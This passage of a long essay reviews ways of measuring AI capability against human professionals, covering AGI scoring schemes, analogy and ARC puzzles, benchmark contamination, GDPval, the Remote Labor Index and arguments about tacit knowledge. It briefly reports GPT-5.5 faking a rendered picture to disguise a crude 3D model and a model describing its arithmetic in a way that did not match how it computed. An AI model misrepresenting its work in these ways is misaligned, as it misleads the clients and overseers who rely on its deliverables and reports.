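| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
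| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores don't describe today's systems, but they show how two reasonable standards can lead to opposite verdicts on much the same technology. Chen and colleagues count strong results in many fields as enough, while Hendrycks and his co-authors look for gaps and found a complete gap in long-term memory.

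Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for storing memories would get 9 of the 20 points for those two abilities, so its speed would partly make up for being unable to learn anything lasting. Reynolds adds that many models at the time worked around their inability to store memories by using very long prompts or searching stored files.

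*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way to combine the scores, so that strength in one ability makes up less for weakness in another. With each score s written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the combined score is

M = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

If p is 1, M is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. If p is ½, low scores count for more, and GPT-5 gets about 49%. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, and GPT-5's result falls to zero because one of its scores is zero. The proposal compares systems over a range of values of p instead of choosing one.

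Neither extreme is right for every purpose, because how much a gap should count depends on what the score is for. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. The geometric mean would give him a score close to zero, which seems absurd as a measure of his intelligence. David Duffy, writing on Daily Nous, similarly compares the weaknesses of LLMs to those of neurological patients whom nobody would call unintelligent. But Molaison couldn't have managed a client's affairs for a year.

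*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities before anyone looks at a system's results, so a developer can't pass by choosing only the abilities its system does well on. But it criticises the definition for not requiring a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions, and for not making clear whether doing well only when prompted is enough.

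### Lessons from a horse and a puppet show

Melanie Mitchell, who had earlier questioned the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study babies and animals. Those researchers also have to find out what a creature can do without being able to rely on its own account. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that science still lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In 2026 Mitchell published six principles for better tests in *AI Magazine*, which she had set out in a lecture at the end of 2025:

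1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Try to find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate what a system is able to do from what a particular test lets it show.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that go against expectations.

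*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* illustrates control experiments with the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with his view of the questioner's face blocked. Hans failed in both conditions. He had been watching for small changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping.

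Working out what a test result shows can take many years. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill, with one puppet that helped it up and another that pushed it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that the babies preferred kindness. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first group challenged these results in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet. Mitchell says that tests of AI rarely get this kind of scrutiny.

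### Changing the alphabet

Mitchell and Martha Lewis varied the items in a set of letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A 2023 study by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had found that GPT-3 beat people on most analogy tests in a set that included puzzles like this one.

Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with an altered alphabet. For example, if t and g swap places, g follows s, and the answer is pqrg instead of pqrt. They also replaced the letters with symbols in a stated order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. A solver that has learned the rule "take the next item" should cope with a new order, but one that relies on having often seen s followed by t will not.

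Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the models' weakness might be counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must track each letter's position, and LLMs of that time were bad at this. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. By Mitchell's distinction, the models may have had the ability to draw analogies without being able to show it on this test. An employer could give the model the same tool, so the result with programs is more useful for practical purposes.

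In a 2026 paper, Mitchell, Claire Stevenson and others found that children as well as adults could apply what they knew about letter puzzles to Greek letters and symbols, while the models they tested could not. But those models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

Researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages written by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps are the same. OpenAI's later model o1 did much better on both kinds but still did worse on unlikely sentences, so a test using only likely sentences would have made it look more reliable than it was.

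Progress has been fastest on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's model scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle, almost 10,000 times cheaper than o3.

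A correct grid doesn't guarantee that the solver found the intended rule. Mitchell's group gave simpler puzzles of this kind to people and to three models, o3, Claude and Gemini, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle, people described the objects as horizontal or vertical, while Gemini found a pattern in the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours in its text version. The models did badly when given pictures instead of numbers, although they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid.

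Mitchell argues that the stated rules reflect how the models got their answers, since the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced. This match is limited evidence, because a model's account can fit its answer without describing how it got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 in columns fit its answer of 95, but it had not added in columns. Mitchell calls such reports only a first approximation to an explanation.

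### When the exam paper leaks

Even a well-designed test loses its value if the questions leak into the training data. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions and can solve a fraction a of the rest. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model has memorized the answers to 40% of a test's questions from its training data and can solve half of the rest, it scores 70%, though it can solve only half of any new questions. AI researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination. Models can also benefit when the training data contains many near copies of a question, together with their answers, even if the question itself isn't there.

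SWE-bench Verified shows that contamination can affect a test of real professional tasks. Until early 2026, it was one of the main programming benchmarks. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects. For each one, the model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of automated tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are public too.

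In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* since September 2026.

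Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but these errors don't cancel out. A faulty test may accept only code that resembles the original fix, so a good programmer who independently finds another solution fails, while a model that has memorized the original passes. A higher score on such problems could therefore be a sign of memory rather than greater ability.

OpenAI produced this version of the benchmark in 2024, so it was criticising its own work. It also competes with the companies whose scores the audit calls into question. The audit implies that small differences between high scores on this benchmark mean very little. It doesn't show that models are bad at programming, since they may do equally well on new problems.

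### Games that nobody has seen before

In March 2026, ARC Prize released its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, which it designed to make memorising much less useful. Each item is a small computer game without instructions, and the player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for the official scores. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people.

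At the release, no leading model scored above 0.5%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day, which ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

- 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, keeps a record of earlier moves and carries out its choices. This one treats every company's model alike, so ARC Prize uses it for comparisons.
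- 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use features that its own developer designed to manage long records. In this case the developer was OpenAI.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that it has almost no room left to improve its score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) objects to taking the higher figure as a measure of the model. The objection is fair if someone wants to compare Astra with Claude Opus 5, since only one of them had the harness. But the harness, which is the software around the model, can't play the games on its own, and companies buy the two together. People also do better at a long game when they may take notes. For a claim about finished work, the higher score counts, provided that the same harness also helps with other long tasks.

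Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have memorised, because Astra had to learn the rules of unfamiliar games as it played. This also weakens the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, made earlier in 2026, that current systems succeed mostly on familiar tests.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months may have happened because models became much better at learning new things in general, because developers trained them on many similar games, or both. Training on similar games would help with this test more than with anything else. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to try the same models on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like a computer game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and its games don't test whether a system can read a balance sheet or remember a client from one month to the next.

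## Does matching people on tasks mean matching them at knowledge work?

Performance on games and letter puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do paid work, so some researchers test AI systems on tasks that an employer or client would pay for. The systems appear much closer to professionals on one of the best-known tests than on another.

### Two tests made from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and in each sector chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a written request, often some files, and a professional's finished work that took about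 seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's. Nobody told them which was which, though the models' style sometimes gave them away, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI has an interest in the results, but it published a first ranking with a competitor at the top. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

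A loss on GDPval doesn't always mean the model's work was unusable. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's work. Professional judgement varies, with two graders agreeing only 71% of the time.

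*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI produced it. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, receives the same brief and files. Three evaluators decide by majority whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

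Manus, the best agent at first, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% of all deliverables had corrupted files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from mid-2026: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%. Evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects at that point, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the rest.

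| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, slides and spreadsheets | 3D models, drawings, video, audio and web pages |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| A model succeeds if | A grader thinks its work equals or beats the professional's | A reasonable client would accept its work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
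| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The type of output probably explains much of the gap. Brand and Burnham's review of both tests for Epoch AI notes that evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects tend to involve images, sound and video. AI systems are generally weaker at these than at text. The first agents also had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours and provides more than 30 professional applications, which partly explains the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software, so these changes cannot account for the whole rise.

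The length of the projects is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects took freelancers longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

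Neither test has 100% as its human level. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval and never tied, each would win half the time, so a model that wins 60% and loses 26% is ahead of the professionals on these tasks, at least in the graders' opinion. The Remote Labor Index compares each agent's work with one freelancer's finished work, so its scores don't show how often a second freelancer would pass. That rate might be well below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 15.8%.

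Newer models are harder to compare with people, because human grading is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But its version of the test uses an AI judge and ranks models against one another, not against professionals. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators gave it 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To grade such work properly, it would have to open the files in professional software and inspect them. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. The picture looked good, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude.

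### Twenty steps in a row

Both tests score one piece of work at a time, while a job links many pieces together. Suppose that a project has 20 steps, that each depends on the ones before it, and that a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If nobody checks anything and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole project right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The system therefore fails almost two times in three, even though each step looks reliable. Checking can change this a great deal. Let p be the chance that a step is right at first, d the share of errors that a checker notices, and r the share of noticed errors that the system then repairs. The reliability of each step becomes

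q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p at 95%, a checker that detects 80% of errors raises q to 99% if the system repairs every error detected, and the whole project then succeeds 82% of the time. If the system repairs only half of the detected errors, q is 97% and the project succeeds 54% of the time. The timing of the checks also matters. If a perfect checker is used only at the end, and the system starts again after every failure, the system must carry out about 56 steps on average to get one good result. If the checker is used after each step, and the system repeats only the failed steps, it needs about 21.

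The steps in real projects vary in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, longer projects would fail more often, but the Remote Labor Index shows that they don't. A single step that a model can't do is enough to ruin a short project, while a long one may consist mostly of steps it does well. People make mistakes in long projects too, which is why firms have supervisors and reviewers. A fair comparison would put human and AI work through the same checks.

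The Center for AI Safety improved its agent's results by adding a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the second agent accepts the work or the budget runs out.

When people do the checking, it takes up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the time for a task when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

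T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes on a task that would take an expert 404 minutes without it. The expert then needed 109 minutes to review the model's work, which had a 39% chance of being good enough. If it wasn't, she had to do the task herself. The expected total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Although the model alone is 90 times as fast as the expert, using it makes her only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, she would have been slower than without it.

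If she spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, a model that always succeeded would make her only about 3.6 times as fast. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% success rate, which counts ties as successes, she would be about 1.8 times as fast if the other times stayed the same. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the calculation doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a professional's work, which makes the model look worse than it should.

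### Six days on an open question

Research is a harder test because nobody can specify all the steps in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Neither paper had been published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. They had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

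The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their rented computers, although most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

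The agents had a critic, a separate agent that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their experiments. In the formula for 20 steps, d was fairly high and r was low. The critic's quality is also uncertain, because it reviewed only bad papers, and a critic that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

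Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team got a similar result when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had not yet tried Opus 5 or Fable 5. The human standard was also very high. The original researchers had spent months on these questions, and most knowledge workers could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that these agents matched leading researchers, but much weaker evidence about whether they can do an ordinary analyst's work.

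### Knowing more than anyone can tell

The agents' difficulty in telling a fatal fault from a minor one brings to mind an old observation about expertise. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that skilled people mostly respond to whole situations, with the help of a body and a shared way of life, rather than following rules. His main target was programs that relied on facts and rules written by hand.

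The computer scientist Peter Denning revived this argument in 2026 in "Turing's Mistake", which SciTechDaily describes and quotes. Denning thinks AI research took a wrong turn when it accepted two of Turing's ideas from 1950: that intelligence could exist apart from a body and run as software, and that a machine could demonstrate intelligence in an imitation game. He lists five forms of tacit knowledge that, in his view, machines cannot learn:

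- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- practical skills
- the cultural and historical background that a society shares

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical form that it can process.
2. People cannot put their tacit knowledge into such a form, because they cannot fully express it and scientists don't know how the body holds it.
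3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. Computers are therefore unlikely to reach human-level intelligence.

Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". His main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which still weren't enough to make computer programs experts. Denning also gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully.

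He thinks LLMs have the same problem because they handle only words, and words get their meaning from tacit knowledge. Whether a remark is sincere or sarcastic depends on its context, which depends on earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, and so on without end. Making the networks larger would not give them this background. He allows that neural networks may develop tacit knowledge of their own, but he expects that people won't be able to understand it, just as machines cannot understand ours.

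### What LLMs learn without being told

Cyc's failure shows how hard it is to write common sense down, but LLM developers don't try to. Nobody gave Misra and Mahowald's small models a rule for phrases like "a beautiful five days", yet the models learned much about this construction from related phrases. Most native speakers couldn't state the rule either. Neural networks have also learned to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, by training on photographs. So people can fail to express what they know and still leave enough examples for a machine to learn from. Denning overlooks this possibility in the second step of his argument.

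Denning's remark about machine tacit knowledge makes the problem worse. If a network can hold knowledge that nobody encoded and nobody can express, the difficulty of expressing human knowledge can't be what keeps a network from acquiring it. Denning could reply that the network's version would be alien to us, but that would be a difference in process, and a client can still get a good contract from a system that works in an alien way. The violinist example has a similar problem. Denning says that a robot couldn't know how the musician feels while playing, but the audience pays to hear the music.

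Dreyfus anticipated part of this reply. In a later edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoid some of his objections to hand-written rules. But he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared their needs and had something like their bodies.

A weaker version of the argument, that only some tacit knowledge leaves traces a model can learn from, is more plausible. An editor may be unable to say why she cuts a sentence, but a model can learn what she does from thousands of drafts with her corrections. A manager's sense that two colleagues don't trust each other may never be recorded. An AI system could get that kind of knowledge only if people told it, or if it worked alongside them for some time.

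GDPval leaves out work that needs a lot of tacit knowledge or communication between people. It did test GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length, without hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context, which partly supports Denning's point. Professionals would probably also do worse with less information, though in a real office they could ask for it, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would do as much worse as GPT-5 did.

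### Stephen Hawking and a brain in a vat

Many who stress tacit knowledge also believe that intelligence needs a body. In a *Nature* commentary that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say they think this requirement is a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, as they would a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not reduce his intelligence.

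Daniel Story, another reader, replies that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling movement, so the alien might be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. Their own definition compares machines with humans, so they can hardly call that comparison biased. Because the definition says "almost all", a system that lacks control of movement could still meet it, but they would then need to say which tasks a system may fail.

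Will Conner objects that Hawking was an embodied person who acted on his own initiative. Hawking also had ordinary use of his body until his early twenties, so his life shows that someone can keep a great mind after losing most movement, but not that a mind can develop without a body. Conner suggests that the real requirement may be receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again does this in a limited way, but it gets no such feedback on a building site.

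### Work that happens between people

Much office work involves dealing with other people. In a column on Suleyman's forecast, The Irish Times describes a study of Norwegian workers in which meetings took up 12% of working hours and 14% of wage bills. Most of this time went on planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects. Firms with high pay and high revenue devoted more resources to meetings, and workers' wages tended to grow faster where meetings were more frequent and intensive. These correlations don't prove that meetings make firms successful, since successful firms may have more to coordinate.

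These figures leave 88% of working hours outside meetings, so meetings alone don't protect most office work from automation. But meetings do limit how much time a firm can save. If AI did everything else instantly and people still spent as long in meetings, the firm would get its work done about eight times as fast. If AI only halved the time for everything else, meetings would rise from 12% of working time to about 21%. The column argues that faster production may also create more need for coordination. It cites the accounting firm PwC's analysis of a billion job adverts, which found that employers increasingly wanted management and teamwork skills for junior roles exposed to AI.

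An AI agent can read a meeting's transcript or send messages to everyone involved, but neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether it can persuade a reluctant department or whether colleagues would tell it what they really think. In building the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working with a client or a team, and they warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work.

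### Factories after steam

Even a system that can do a job may take a long time to change how firms work. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, argued this in a 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He separates four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage, the slowest, to take decades.

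Narayanan's example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced only the engine with electric power, which brought little benefit. It took about 40 years to develop factories that made good use of electricity, with power wherever a machine needed it and a layout built around the assembly line. Firms also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks that people who expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers are making the same mistake as the factory owners.

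The analogy may not hold if AI systems can do much of the reorganising themselves, which electric motors couldn't. Narayanan makes an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. His argument is also about how soon firms will benefit, so it doesn't count against a claim that AI can do the work.

### The people around the machine

In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Olivia Guest (2026) treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts appear to do people's cognitive work. Her examples include the abacus, which takes over some mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock, which took over from the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers. She classifies these relationships as harmful when they displace human thinking, beneficial when they enhance it, and neutral when they replace it. She argues that human thinking is still involved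 in all of them, and that people understand AI badly when they overlook it.

GDPval is a good example of what she means. Before a model starts, a professional has identified the task, gathered the files and written a precise request, and other people have reviewed the task about five times. The model then works for a few minutes, and an expert spends over an hour judging the result. Reporting only the model's score or speed leaves out most of the human work.

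But professionals also depend on other people's work. A junior lawyer gets instructions from a partner, uses templates that colleagues wrote and has her drafts corrected. If we count the human labour around the machine, we should also count the labour around the lawyer, and compare how much help each needs to produce work of the same quality. Guest's definition is also broad enough to cover alarm clocks, so we cannot use it to tell how much of a job a particular system can take over.

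### What agents can already finish

The strongest evidence on the other side is how much work agents now complete with little or no help. When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent completed about 6 of its 240 projects successfully, and less than a year later the best agent completed about 38. Each was a whole project that a professional had also completed. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on complex engineering for days with very few interventions. The same researchers list other tests in which agents have beaten experts at parts of AI research, such as making small language models train faster. The agents won where a program could score each attempt, which allows an agent to try many ideas and keep whatever works.

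The gains also appear to extend across many kinds of text work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of task, and describe progress as broad and continuous. They chose text tasks that an LLM could attempt, so the finding doesn't extend to meetings or site visits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* goes further, claiming that the model handles "the most demanding professional work" with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement. OpenAI sells the model, so this needs independent tests.

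The economic effects are less clear than the scores. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project in the Remote Labor Index, far less than the average freelancer's price of $633. But it passed on only 15.8% of them, so if it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, plus the cost of checking which results were acceptable. A client who knew in advance which projects it would pass would save a lot of money. Clients may also ask for more work when AI is involved. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports research with Upwork finding that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from such a finding, and projects that call for AI may be larger for other reasons.

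Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on these tests to change jobs before it replaces them, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They think researchers will need tests that follow work from start to finish, in the messy conditions of a real workplace, to find out whether AI can take over whole jobs.
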